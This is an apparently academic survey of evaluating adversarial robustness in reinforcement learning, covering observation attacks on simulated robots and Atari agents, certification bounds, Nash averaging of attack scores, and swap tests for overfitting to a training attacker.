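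Suppose the robot must choose its posture before it can feel the wind. Bracing for the right wind earns a reward of 10, bracing for the wrong one earns 0, and crouching earns 7 either way.

| Posture | Wind from the north | Wind from the south | Even mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brace for north | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Brace for south | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Crouch | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Crouching solves the max-min problem because its worst-case return is 7, compared with 0 for either brace. But a robot trained against a fixed wind doesn't learn to crouch. Against a steady north wind, bracing for north earns 10 and crouching earns only 7, so a learner that maximises its return learns to brace. It then earns 10 against the training attacker and 0 against a new attacker that blows from the south, so the overfitting gap is 10.

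Continuing to train doesn't necessarily help. When the robot braces for north, the attacker can adapt by switching to south, and when the robot then braces for south, the attacker switches back. If each side always moves to its best reply, this cycle repeats forever and the robot never crouches. The robot's return is 10 if training stops just after its own turn and 0 if training stops just after the attacker's, but its worst-case return is 0 either way.

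The loop ends if the wind comes from either side with equal probability in each episode, because bracing then earns 5 on average and crouching 7. Crouching remains the best reply as long as the probability of a north wind is between 30 and 70 per cent. With such a wind, neither player can gain by changing its behaviour, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) proves that a victim's policy in any equilibrium with its attacker has the highest possible worst-case return.

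The attacker has to randomise in training, although a deterministic one is enough for testing, because the order of moves is different. In a test, the policy is frozen and the attacker replies to it. A robot that has to commit first can guarantee itself 7. In training, the policy can reply to the attacker, and it can earn 10 against a wind fixed to one side. Both orders give 7 only when the wind can be randomised.

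Adding randomness to the attacker network's output doesn't solve the problem. Vinitsky and colleagues note that the usual network draws each push from a bell curve. A narrow curve produces wind from practically one direction, which the robot can counteract. A wide curve produces gusts that largely cancel out. For example, a hundred independent gusts of +1 or −1 average to within about 0.1 of zero. Neither curve produces a wind that blows steadily from the north in one episode and from the south in the next. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained the robot against a population of attackers, picking one at random for each episode.

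The same argument applies to false readings. Suppose an attacker with a budget of 0.05 always adds 0.05 to the reading for how far the torso leans. A policy can learn to subtract 0.05, which cancels the attack. If a new attacker subtracts 0.05 instead, a true lean of 0.20 appears as 0.15 and the policy acts as if it were 0.10. The error is 0.10, twice the attack budget, whereas a policy that used its readings uncorrected would be off by only 0.05. Without any attack, the policy that learned the correction is still off by 0.05, so this form of overfitting may also reduce natural return.

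The example applies only to tasks where different disturbances call for opposite responses. Vinitsky and colleagues expect a population of attackers to bring no extra variety where a policy has only one way to fail. The result also depends on the rewards chosen. If crouching earned 11, a robot trained against a single wind would learn to crouch. If it earned only 4, a robot that tossed a coin before each episode to decide which way to brace would do better, averaging 5 against either wind. The example therefore isn't evidence that the crouching WocaR agent was robust.

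### Can alternating training avoid the loop?

Real training methods take small steps, so they need not jump from one defence to the other, but small steps alone do not make a policy hard to exploit. Liu and colleagues tested several training schemes on rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. A player that always chooses rock has a worst-case return of −1, while one that chooses each move with equal probability has 0. In four of the schemes, the two players updated either simultaneously or in turn, and both either took small gradient steps or jumped to their best reply. The policy remained easy to exploit in all four.

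The scheme that succeeded let the attacker find its best reply before each small policy update. The wind example helps explain why this works. When the robot leans slightly towards bracing for north, the attacker switches to the south wind, and when the robot shifts a little too far the other way, the attacker switches back. Over one update in each wind, a brace gains in proportion to 10 + 0 = 10 and the crouch in proportion to 7 + 7 = 14. A slow learner facing a fast attacker therefore trains in roughly the mixed wind that rewards crouching.

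Liu and colleagues proved that this scheme approaches the best possible worst-case return, as does a less computationally demanding version in which the attacker also takes gradient steps, but much larger ones. The guarantee covers only policies stored as tables, in environments with finite numbers of states and actions, and it applies to the average over all the policies produced during training, not to the last one. The less demanding version can still be very slow. For a permitted shortfall of δ, the proof uses learning rates proportional to δ⁴ for the attacker and δ⁸ for the policy. Ignoring other constants, a shortfall of 0.1 would require the attacker's learning rate to be 10,000 times the policy's.

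Their experiments used less extreme ratios. In Kuhn poker, a card game small enough for a computer to find the best reply exactly, policies that trained against this reply became the hardest to exploit, and training against a sufficiently fast attacker gave nearly the same result. In RoboSumo, where two simulated robots wrestle, new attackers trained against the finished policies had the least success against those that had learned more slowly than their opponents.

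ATLA doesn't follow this procedure. Zhang and colleagues alternated one policy update with one attacker update in all their experiments, "for simplicity". The loop could therefore have occurred, although this doesn't show that it did. The theorem doesn't clearly apply to ATLA anyway, because in Liu and colleagues' setting the victim observes the true state and the attacker controls another agent in the same world.

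Observation attacks also make it less clear which policy training should aim for. In an ordinary decision process, some deterministic policy is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example with falsified observations in which some random policies beat every deterministic one, and no policy is best from every state because raising the worst-case return from one state lowers it from another. "The most robust policy" is therefore not well defined until someone decides how much weight to give each starting state.

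### Limits that hold for every attacker

Testing π against more attackers can lower the upper bound on W(π). A lower bound requires a certificate, a mathematical proof that covers every attacker in the threat model, including those nobody has trained.

The easiest thing to certify is a single action. Interval bounds start with the range of each reading and calculate the range of each unit in the network, layer by layer. Take a toy network with one reading x, two hidden units and one motor command a:

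h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1), h₂ = max(0, x), a = h₁ − 2h₂

If the true reading is 1 and the budget is 0.1, x lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Then h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0.9 and 1.1. Combining the extremes gives a range for a of −1.4 to −0.6. The real command is always −1, because (2x − 1) − 2x = −1 for every x. The interval calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as if an attacker could set them separately, although both depend on the same reading.

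Convex relaxation reduces this waste by bounding each unit with straight lines that depend on the reading. In the toy network the lines are exact and the limits shrink to −1. Where a unit may switch on or off within the box, the lines leave some slack, which tends to accumulate from layer to layer. Neither method ever certifies a fragile action, though both may fail to certify a robust one.

Zhang and colleagues used such limits on four Atari games to measure an "action certification rate", the share of actions in an episode that no permitted attack could change. Attacks could shift each pixel by at most one step on its 256-step brightness scale. The rate was zero for ordinary agents, agents trained on attacked frames, and agents smoothed with a gradient search, although the smoothed agents kept the maximum score of 21 in Pong under a ten-iteration PGD attack. An agent with a rate of zero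 may still be robust, but the evidence for that is limited to the attacks researchers have tried.

If every action in an episode is certified not to change under attack, the return is certified too. The first action stays the same, so the next state does as well, and the same holds for every later step. A single uncertified action can break this guarantee. If 99 per cent of actions are certified, an episode of 1,000 steps contains ten at which an attacker might change the action, and after the first change the game may enter states that the calculation never covered. The problem is harder for robots, because a false reading nearly always changes a motor command slightly. Even with a limit on the change to each command, bounding the return requires knowing how small errors grow in the physics.

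#### Smoothing with noise

Randomised smoothing, a method from image classification, deliberately adds random noise to the readings. It relies on a small shift being hard to detect in a lot of noise, rather than on analysing the network. In 2021, Aounon Kumar and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning in Policy Smoothing, as did Fan Wu and colleagues in CROP. Liu and colleagues count both among the methods that achieve provable robustness to changes in an agent's inputs.

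The basic calculation is short. Suppose that the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that some outcome has probability p without an attack. If an attacker shifts the readings by a total distance d, the probability of that outcome is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If a robot reaches a return of 3,000 in 90 per cent of noisy episodes and d is half of σ, it still does so in at least 78 per cent. In reinforcement learning, an attacker can also adapt each shift to what has happened so far, which a proof for single images doesn't cover and a proof for whole episodes must.

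The usual attack budgets for robot tasks are very large by this measure. The distance d is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the changes in an episode. On Walker2d, an attacker may change 17 readings by 0.05 at each of 1,000 steps, so d can reach 0.05 × √17,000, or about 6.5. For d/σ to be as low as 1, the noise would need a standard deviation of 6.5. The readings vary by only about 1 after rescaling, so a robot could hardly walk with that much noise. This kind of certificate suits shorter episodes or attackers with a small total budget. It also applies only to the policy with the noise added, not to the original policy.

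#### Bounding the loss of return

The theorem behind SA-PPO's smoothing penalty limits how much return a policy can lose based on how much its actions change. In the version that Andam and colleagues corrected, the loss is at most 2RD/(1 − γ)², where D is the average distance between the policy's action probabilities on true and worst-case readings. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1 (R = 1), this bound is 20,000D. The loss can't exceed 200 in that case, so the bound is informative only when D is below 0.01.

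The proof adds two losses. Changed actions may earn less immediate reward, which reduces the return by at most 2RD/(1 − γ), or 200D. They also lead to different states with different rewards, which reduces it by at most 2γRD/(1 − γ)², or 19,800D. The 2020 version left out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the first part, so its constant was 19,802 instead of 20,000. That correction hardly matters in practice, but replacing the largest distance in any state with the average makes a bigger difference. If a policy has a distance of 0.5 in one of every 500 states it visits and zero elsewhere, the largest distance gives an uninformative bound of 10,000, while the average distance of 0.001 gives a bound of 20.

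Liu and colleagues, who derived the same constant for attacks through another agent, warn that it may be loose when γ is close to 1. But no much smaller constant can hold for all tasks. For example, suppose a robot earns 1 per step while upright and −1 per step forever after a fall. It never falls without an attack, so its discounted return is 100. If an attacker can induce a fatal action with probability 0.001 at each step, D is 0.001 and the return drops to about 82, a loss of 18 compared with a bound of 20. A useful guarantee for robots would therefore have to use facts about the task, such as how easily the robot recovers from a stumble.

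The condition on D is also strict. If a policy draws a single motor command from a bell curve, moving the centre of the curve by only 2.5 per cent of its standard deviation produces a distance of 0.01. Researchers often switch off this randomness after training, as Andam and colleagues did for their final agents. Even a tiny change in the command then produces a distance of 1. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with policies that are deterministic from the start, so they added noise to the actions to make the distance meaningful.

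Even so, the bound can be useful in training. Andam and colleagues' RaC-SA method increases the smoothing penalty whenever an estimate of the bound exceeds a chosen share of the natural return. On Walker2d, the lowest return under attack was 3,866 with RaC-SA, compared with 401 with an ordinary smoothing penalty. To make the method practical, they estimated R from recent episodes and dropped a term for the change between successive policies, so the estimated bound is not guaranteed to hold. On Hopper, they set the tolerated loss to 20 per cent, but attackers reduced the return from 2,276 to 1,074, a loss of 53 per cent.

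#### What a certificate rules out

If a policy's return has a proven lower bound L, no attacker in the threat model can push the return below L. The true worst case then lies between L and the lowest return that any attack has achieved. When these two values are close, no untried attacker in the threat model can do much more damage than the attacks already tried, even if the policy has overfitted to its training attacker. For the four simulated robots at their usual attack budgets, the general bound on return is so loose that L is far below the lowest return achieved.

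A certificate applies only to its threat model. A proof for reading errors of up to 0.05 doesn't cover errors of 0.06, a slippery floor or someone pushing the robot. A certificate also doesn't show that the policy performs well. A policy that ignores its readings and always sends the same motor commands has a distance of zero in every state, so the theorem certifies that no false reading can reduce its return, even if the robot falls over immediately.

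## Scores of one policy under several attack algorithms

No certificate gives a useful bound for the simulated robots, so researchers judge a robust policy by its return under several attack algorithms. The papers that introduced PA-ATLA in 2021 and WocaR in 2022 listed these returns for many policies. Their figures are now historical, but they can still be used to test for overfitting, because ATLA trains its policy against SA-RL attackers and PA-ATLA trains against PA-AD attackers. If a policy learns to resist only the kind of attacker it trained with, it should do well under that attack and badly under the other.

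### The tables of 2021 and 2022

The table below combines results from Sun et al. and Liang et al. Each cell gives the return under SA-RL, then under PA-AD, with the difference in brackets. Each return is an average over 50 episodes under the most damaging attacker the researchers found with that algorithm.

| Policy | Trained against | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
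| SA-PPO | no attacker | 1,076 / 856 (220) | 2,908 / 1,042 (1,866) | 3,028 / 2,512 (516) | 2,511 / −1,296 (3,807) |
| RADIAL | no attacker | 1,722 / 1,439 (283) | 3,320 / 1,395 (1,925) | 3,253 / 2,674 (579) | 3,188 / 1,544 (1,644) |
| WocaR | no attacker | 2,390 / 2,579 (−189) | 3,770 / 2,722 (1,048) | 5,365 / 4,269 (1,096) | 3,822 / 3,164 (658) |
| ATLA | SA-RL | 1,772 / 1,232 (540) | 3,663 / 1,224 (2,439) | 5,058 / 2,576 (2,482) | 3,765 / 220 (3,545) |
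| PA-ATLA | PA-AD | 1,529 / 2,521 (−992) | 3,450 / 2,248 (1,202) | 4,872 / 3,840 (1,032) | 3,694 / 2,986 (708) |

Two comparisons look like overfitting at first sight. On Ant, the ATLA policy gets a return of 3,765 under SA-RL, the algorithm it trained with, but only 220 under PA-AD. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA policy gets 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under SA-RL.

On all four robots, the ranking of ATLA and PA-ATLA also reverses between the two attackers. ATLA scores 71 to 243 points higher under SA-RL, and PA-ATLA scores 1,024 to 2,766 points higher under PA-AD. Sun and colleagues noticed this and wrote that a policy may adapt to the type of attacker it meets in training. They also pointed out that PA-ATLA loses little under SA-RL and gains a lot under PA-AD, so they considered it the more robust method overall.

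Liang and colleagues suspected overfitting on the Walker2d robot, where they saw the one-legged hop. On this robot, the PA-ATLA policy has a return of 2,248 under PA-AD and 3,450 under SA-RL. PA-AD, the attack algorithm used in its training, lowers its return the most, whereas a policy specialised against PA-AD should do better under PA-AD than under other attacks.

The hopping agent may still have overfitted to the attacker it was trained against. The PA-AD attackers in the table are new ones, and neither paper reports the return against the original training attacker. A policy that had overfitted to that attacker could do badly against all the new ones, including those from the same algorithm, so the table can reveal only specialisation against an attack algorithm.

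### Allowing for the strength of the attack

PA-AD is usually the stronger algorithm, so most policies do worse under it than under SA-RL, however they were trained. This is partly because SA-RL attackers are harder to train. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings for each algorithm against an ordinary PPO policy on Walker2d. Only one SA-RL attacker reduced the return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. About a fifth of the PA-AD attackers reduced it to below 2,000.

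A reference policy that trained against neither algorithm shows how much of a difference comes from attack strength. Call the tested policy π, the reference ρ, the algorithm used in training A and the other one B. The part of the difference that strength doesn't explain is

[J(π, A) − J(π, B)] − [J(ρ, A) − J(ρ, B)].

For PA-ATLA on Hopper, with WocaR as the reference, this is (2,521 − 1,529) − (2,579 − 2,390) = 992 − 189 = 803. The two policies do about equally well under PA-AD, but PA-ATLA does much worse under SA-RL. The result is 1,212 with SA-PPO as the reference and 1,275 with RADIAL. The subtraction assumes that a stronger attack reduces every policy's return by about the same number of points, but percentages lead to the same conclusion. PA-ATLA keeps 73 per cent of its natural return under PA-AD and 44 per cent under SA-RL, while WocaR keeps 71 and 66 per cent.

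The more dramatic result on Ant is weaker evidence of specialisation. ATLA's returns there differ by 3,545 points across attacks, but those of SA-PPO, which trained against no attacker, differ by 3,807. ATLA therefore shows no specialisation relative to SA-PPO, although its gap is 2,887 points larger than WocaR's. The conclusion depends on which of the two is the reference. SA-PPO is arguably fairer because this version of ATLA includes the same smoothing penalty, but the choice is debatable.

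On the other three robots, ATLA has the largest difference in the table in favour of SA-RL, whichever reference we use. PA-ATLA has a clear difference in favour of its own algorithm only on Hopper. On Walker2d, it does 664 points better than we would predict from SA-PPO and 154 points worse than we would predict from WocaR. If the tables are evidence of specialisation, that evidence is stronger for ATLA than for PA-ATLA, whose gait raised the suspicion.

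Each row also describes only one policy, which the researchers chose for its medium performance among 21 or 30. Another policy from the same method might behave differently. The standard error of the 803 points on Hopper, about 70, includes only the variation between episodes, not between training runs.

Both papers also report shorter runs, which give an idea of this variation. When ATLA was trained for 2 million steps on Walker2d, PA-AD reduced its return to 516 in one paper and 1,544 in the other. PA-ATLA's return on Hopper was 95 points lower under PA-AD than under SA-RL in the 2021 paper's short run, but 574 points higher in the 2022 paper's. So even the best example of specialisation in the table did not appear in every run.

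The reported spread between episodes is uncertain too. For ATLA on HalfCheetah under PA-AD, both papers report an average of 2,576, but the standard deviation is 1,548 in the 2021 paper and 548 in the 2022 one. Several other pairs of entries have the same average but different standard deviations.

Training against one algorithm can also help against another. Sun and colleagues trained agents for the Atari game BankHeist against MinBest, the one-step attack that Huang and colleagues used in 2017. Compared with ordinary training, this raised the score under MinBest from 697 to 813 and the score under PA-AD from 284 to 521. The gain was larger under PA-AD, even though the ag
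ent was not trained against it, but the score without an attack fell from 1,228 to 948.

### Averages, minimums and duplicate attacks

Sun and colleagues ranked policies by their average return over five attacks: random noise, MaxDiff, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. On Ant, SA-PPO averages 2,855, about two-thirds of its return of 4,292 with no attack. This average combines very different returns: 4,986, 4,662, 3,412, 2,511 and −1,296. The robot did better under random noise than with no attack, and that result counts as much in the average as the negative one.

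The average is the expected return when an attacker picks one of the five algorithms at random. An attacker who wants to do harm would always pick PA-AD, so the minimum is closer to the worst-case return, although it is only an upper bound on it. Policies can rank differently on the two measures. On Walker2d, SA-PPO has a higher average than ATLA (3,259 against 3,178) but a lower minimum (1,042 against 1,224).

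Averages also depend on how many similar attacks a table includes. Suppose we add a second kind of random noise to the Ant test, and SA-PPO again gets a return of 4,986. Its average rises from 2,855 to 3,210 even though the policy hasn't changed. If we add a near-copy of PA-AD instead, the average falls to 2,163. The minimum stays the same in both cases.

Later papers put more emphasis on the minimum. Nakanishi and colleagues include the worst score across attacks, and Andam and colleagues report the lowest return over Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. To judge whether a policy has overfitted, however, readers also need the return under each attack. A minimum of 1,529 alone doesn't show that the policy did much better under the algorithm it trained with.

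#### Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to average scores that ignores duplicates. It treats a table of scores as a game in which one player chooses a mix of policies to maximise the score and the other chooses a mix of tasks to minimise it. A policy's Nash average is its expected score under the mix of tasks at the Nash equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly.

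Their example has three players, A, B and C, as in rock-paper-scissors. A nearly always beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No player is better than the others, and a plain average gives all three the same rating. If we add a second copy of C, A loses to one more opponent and B beats one more, so a plain average rates B highest. The Nash equilibrium gives A and B a third of the weight each and splits the last third between the two copies of C, so all the ratings stay equal.

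Nash averaging works for attacks if each one is treated as a task. For the three policies that Sun and colleagues tested on Hopper (SA-PPO, ATLA and PA-ATLA), the attacking side uses SA-RL 84 per cent of the time and PA-AD 16 per cent at equilibrium. Random noise, MaxDiff and Robust Sarsa get no weight because they do too little damage. ATLA's Nash average is 0.84 × 1,772 + 0.16 × 1,232, or about 1,686 before rounding the weights. PA-ATLA has the same Nash average, although its plain average is 459 points higher than ATLA's. Adding an exact copy of SA-RL would split the 84 per cent between the two copies and leave the ratings unchanged.

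The ratings depend on which policies are in the table. If we add WocaR to the Hopper example, all the weight moves to SA-RL, because WocaR gets its lowest score under that attack and still outscores every other policy there. ATLA then rates 1,772 and PA-ATLA 1,529, so they are no longer tied, even though neither policy has been retested. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as the data and that its weights can jump after a small change in the scores.

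Balduzzi and colleagues also applied Nash averaging to published scores of 20 players, including a human, on 54 Atari games, and the human tied with the best agents. They concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the agents, which had made the agents look better than people.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the result of Nash averaging may depend on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data, and that users can't give important tasks more weight. In a test against a hostile attacker, it makes sense to count only the most damaging attacks. The lack of control over the weights is a bigger problem for an engineer who worries more about faulty sensors than about sabotage. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), Nash averaging is a rediscovery of a voting rule called maximal lotteries, extended to more general scores.

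For a single policy, the minimum score across attacks is simpler than Nash averaging, ignores duplicate attacks just as well and doesn't depend on which other policies were tested. Nash averaging is more useful for identifying which attacks in a large collection matter. Neither method can account for attacks missing from the evaluation.

### What makes a set of attacks diverse

On Atari games, testing with PGD alone could have missed an important attack. The agents are deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the future score for each possible action and take the action with the highest estimate. SA-DQN adds a smoothing penalty like the one in SA-PPO. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, Liang and colleagues' SA-DQN agent scored 30.0 both without an attack and under ten-step PGD that could shift every pixel by up to 3/255 of the brightness range. PA-AD with the same budget cut the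 score to 9.5.

That budget was larger than the 1/255 for which SA-DQN's developers claimed robustness, but the pattern was similar at 1/255, where PGD left the score at 30.0 and PA-AD reduced it to 20.1. RADIAL's developers claimed robustness up to 3/255. At that budget in RoadRunner, PGD reduced a RADIAL agent's score from 44,675 to 38,576, while PA-AD reduced it to 1,290.

The Freeway result at 1/255 is puzzling because Sun and colleagues wrote that all of the original SA-DQN agent's actions in Freeway were certified at that budget, in which case no attack could have lowered its score. Liang and colleagues presumably trained their own agent that lacked this guarantee.

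PGD probably did worse than PA-AD because it got stuck on the robust agents' networks, not just because it doesn't plan ahead. MinBest doesn't plan either, yet with a single gradient step it cut the Freeway score to 18.3 and the RoadRunner score to 8,476 at 3/255. PGD's extra steps should have made it stronger than MinBest. PGD worked well on ordinary DQNs, reducing their scores in both games to zero. Liang and colleagues tried 50 steps instead of ten against the robust agents, and it made no difference.

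A test therefore needs attacks that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. They can differ in their objective, information about the policy, planning horizon and search method.

#### Objective and planning

Sun and colleagues sorted the simpler attacks into four types by their goal at each step: making the best action less likely, making the worst action more likely, lowering the expected value of the action, or changing the policy's behaviour as much as possible. They proved that each type can miss the strongest attack.

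Suppose a robot comes to a fork. The right path is worth 7. The left path leads to a second fork, where one branch is worth 10 and the other 0. The robot takes the better option 80 per cent of the time at each fork, so the left path is worth 8 on average and is the better choice. An attacker can shift the robot's probability of choosing the better option at either fork by 20 percentage points.

At the second fork, the attacker makes the good branch less likely, which lowers the value of the left path from 8 to 6. An attack that always works against the best action also makes the robot less likely to turn left at the first fork. The robot's expected return is then 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.4. A planning attacker instead makes the robot turn left every time. This looks helpful at the first fork, but it lowers the expected return to 6.

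The same example shows how attacks with different names can be duplicates. Each fork has only two actions, so making the best action less likely, making the worst action more likely and lowering the expected value are all the same attack, and a policy that survives all three has passed only one test. With more actions the three can differ, but Sun and colleagues note that two of them are still equivalent for a deterministic policy.

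#### Knowledge and search

PGD, MaxDiff, Robust Sarsa and PA-AD all follow gradients through the policy's network. If training leaves the network with misleading gradients, all four may fail even though harmful readings exist. SA-RL can still find those readings because it uses no gradients from the policy.

This may explain the Hopper result. In Sun and colleagues' implementation, PA-AD's actor, which searches for the false reading, takes only one gradient step. A policy trained against it could learn to make that step point the wrong way. Consistent with this, the PA-ATLA policy had higher returns under Robust Sarsa (3,002) and PA-AD (2,521) than under SA-RL (1,529). Nobody has checked the policy's gradients, so this explanation is untested.

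Two algorithms with the same objective can produce different results if they search differently. SA-RL and PA-AD would be equally strong with perfect training. But in Pong, a DQN that normally wins by 21 points still won by 20 under SA-RL and lost by 21 under PA-AD. SA-RL has to choose a change for every pixel, which was too much to learn in the available time. On HalfCheetah, which has only 17 readings, SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD to an ordinary policy. Nakanishi and colleagues made their tests more varied by training both SA-RL and PA-AD attackers with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC).

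It would be risky to drop attacks that have previously looked weak. In the two older papers, Robust Sarsa was never the most damaging attack on any of the robust policies. But on Walker2d, it cut the return of Andam and colleagues' retrained PA-ATLA policy to 1,624, while the best SA-RL attacker left it at 4,701.

#### The precedent in image classification

Researchers working on image classifiers had the same problem and largely settled on a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different objectives. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the classification, and the fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes without using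 gradients.

Croce and Hein gave two reasons for combining attacks. Individual attacks fail badly on some classifiers, but at least one always works well. Attacks with similar success rates may also fool a classifier on different images. Suppose two attacks each leave a classifier 60 per cent accurate. If they succeed on the same images, its accuracy against both is still 60 per cent, but if they succeed on entirely different images, it is 20 per cent. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all its attacks fail on it.

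The robot tables instead average each attack's return over all episodes and only then take the lowest. Suppose half of the episodes start with the robot leaning forward and half with it leaning back. One attacker reduces the return to 1,000 after a forward start and 3,000 after a backward one, and another does the reverse. Both average 2,000, but the threat model lets an attacker observe the state, so a combined attacker could use the more damaging method for each start and hold the return to 1,000. Measuring this would take many episodes from each kind of start, because the lower of two single-episode returns would partly reflect chance.

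*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and relates it to a 2019 checklist by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. The checklist recommends using varied attacks, adapting them to the defence and checking that their search has converged. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used a program to choose which attacks to combine. It tested the resulting combination on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that then listed more than 120 defences and their accuracy under AutoAttack.

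This approach doesn't transfer directly to reinforcement learning, because AutoAttack runs with the same settings on every classifier, while SA-RL and PA-AD need tuning for each policy.

### A benchmark from 2026

*RoAd-RL*, the library and benchmark from June 2026, brings some of this standardisation to reinforcement learning. It covers two tasks, landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and driving on a motorway (Highway), with agents trained by DQN, PPO and SAC. Its three attacks are the one-step gradient attack (FGSM), ten-step PGD, and JSMA, which changes only the two most influential readings at each iteration.

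It also includes seven defences, which process the observations before they reach a trained policy. Some average recent readings, for example, and others round them off or try to detect an attack. There are 192 combinations of six agents, four attack settings (the three attacks and no attack) and eight defence settings (the seven defences and no defence). Each ran for 600 episodes spread over five attack budgets from 0 to 0.05. The main score is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the area for the same agent without an attack, so 1 means no loss.

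On LunarLander, the most damaging attack depended on the agent:

| LunarLander agent, no defence | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |

SAC would look more robust than DQN if tested only with FGSM, but less robust if tested only with PGD. The comparison is only rough, because the attack budget limits the change to each reading separately for DQN but the total distance across all readings for SAC.

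FGSM's advantage over PGD on the DQN agent may come from the default settings. Each of PGD's ten steps is a tenth of the budget, so a reading reaches its limit only if all ten steps push it in the same direction. FGSM pushes every reading to its limit in a single step. The paper itself suggests that one gradient step is enough to move the observation across a sensitive decision boundary.

Some results reflect the agents or the defences more than the attacks. The PPO agent on LunarLander scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, apparently better than without an attack, but its policy was already weak, and *RoAd-RL* warns against calling this robustness. A defence that averages recent readings raised the SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752 on LunarLander. On Highway, where the attacks had not harmed the SAC agent, the same defence cut its score from about 1.00 to 0.53. One defence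 that tries to detect attacks lowered the DQN agent's score on LunarLander to about −2.

The benchmark can't yet show whether a policy has overfitted to its training attacker, because none of its agents trained under attack. All three attacks plan only one step at a time and use the policy's gradients, so misleading gradients could make all three fail. They compute each change to the observation using the policy alone, before the defence processes it, so they don't adapt to the defence as the 2019 checklist recommends. The main score is an average over five attack budgets, one of which is zero. The developers plan to add black-box attacks and training under attack, but the June version has no learned attackers such as SA-RL or PA-AD.

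## Swapping attackers between training runs

The swap test checks whether a policy has specialised against one particular attacker, not just against an attack algorithm. Researchers repeat the same training with several random seeds, and each run produces a policy and the attacker it trained against. They then test every policy against every attacker and put the returns in a square table. The diagonal shows each policy against its own training attacker, and the other cells show it against attackers from other runs. All the attackers follow the same threat model, so a policy that has learned generally safe behaviour should do about as well against the other attackers as against its own.

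Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, called such a table a joint-policy correlation matrix. They summarised it by the share of the return that swapping costs,

(D − O)/D,

where D is the mean of the cells on the diagonal and O the mean of all the others. A value of 0 means that swapping costs nothing, and a value of 1 means that the policies lose everything. Suppose three training runs give these returns:

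| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Policy 2 | 900 | 3,200 | 1,100 |
| Policy 3 | 2,600 | 2,400 | 2,800 |

The diagonal cells average (3,000 + 3,200 + 2,800)/3 = 3,000. The other six sum to 9,000 and average 1,500, so the loss is (3,000 − 1,500)/3,000 = 0.5. This figure describes none of the three policies well, so the individual rows are worth reading too. Policies 1 and 2 lose about two-thirds of their return when the attacker changes, while policy 3 loses only 11 per cent.

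Each attacker has the same weight in D as in O, so differences in strength between the attackers largely cancel out, which is an advantage over comparing two attack algorithms. For example, an attacker that takes 500 points off every policy's return lowers both means equally.

A small gap is harder to interpret because two effects on the diagonal scores can cancel out. Each policy has learned to resist the attacker it trained with, which raises the score, and that attacker has learned to harm the policy, which lowers it. If the first effect adds 800 points and the second subtracts 800, the gap is zero even though both the policy and the attacker have specialised.

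Dividing by D also makes the result unreliable when returns are close to zero or negative, as some are on Ant. Even when returns are positive, the result depends on how the designers set the reward. Adding a bonus of 1,000 to every cell of the example would reduce the loss from 0.5 to 0.375 without any change in behaviour. For robots, the difference D − O is often a safer measure.

Lanctot and colleagues devised the measure for pairs of agents that learn side by side in small gridworlds, where each agent sees only part of the map. Each cell in their table contains the two agents' combined reward, averaged over 100 episodes. A policy's reward and its attacker's always sum to zero, so the robot version has to use the policy's return alone. Lanctot and colleagues describe such a version for games in which the players have different roles.

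In Laser Tag, where agents score by hitting each other with a light beam, swapping partners reduced the combined reward from 30.44 to 20.03, a loss of 34 per cent. The losses on two larger maps were 63 and 72 per cent. But the loss was only 0.3 per cent in a game about collecting apples and 2.2 per cent in one about reaching a destination, presumably because each agent's best behaviour in those games depends little on what the other does. A swap test on tasks like these would show little overfitting whatever the training method.

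To reduce overfitting, Lanctot and colleagues trained each new policy against a mixture of policies from a growing pool, a method they called policy-space response oracles. A faster version that trained ten levels of policies in parallel reduced the loss on the three Laser Tag maps to between 5.5 and 15 per cent.

### One attacker or several

Vinitsky and colleagues applied the swap test to robust robot policies in 2020, using Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant. Their attackers add numbers to the policy's motor commands and leave its observations unchanged. The program separately clips the policy's commands to between −1 and 1 and the attacker's additions to between −0.25 and 0.25. If it clipped their sum to 1 instead, an upward push would have no effect on a policy that always sent a command of 1.

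Vinitsky and colleagues trained policies against one, three or five attackers, drawing one at random for each episode. After each batch of episodes, PPO updates the policy and the attackers, and each attacker learns only from the episodes it took part in. The training doesn't reward attackers for differing from one another, so the researchers relied on different starting weights and chance during training to keep the attackers different.

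Each training method ran with ten seeds, and each cell of the swap tables averages 20 episodes. The policies trained against one attacker had high returns on the diagonal, where each policy faces the attacker from its own training run. These are the returns researchers would normally see at the end of training. Their performance was "extremely sub-par" against an attacker from any other seed. The policies trained against three attackers generally kept their returns across the whole table.

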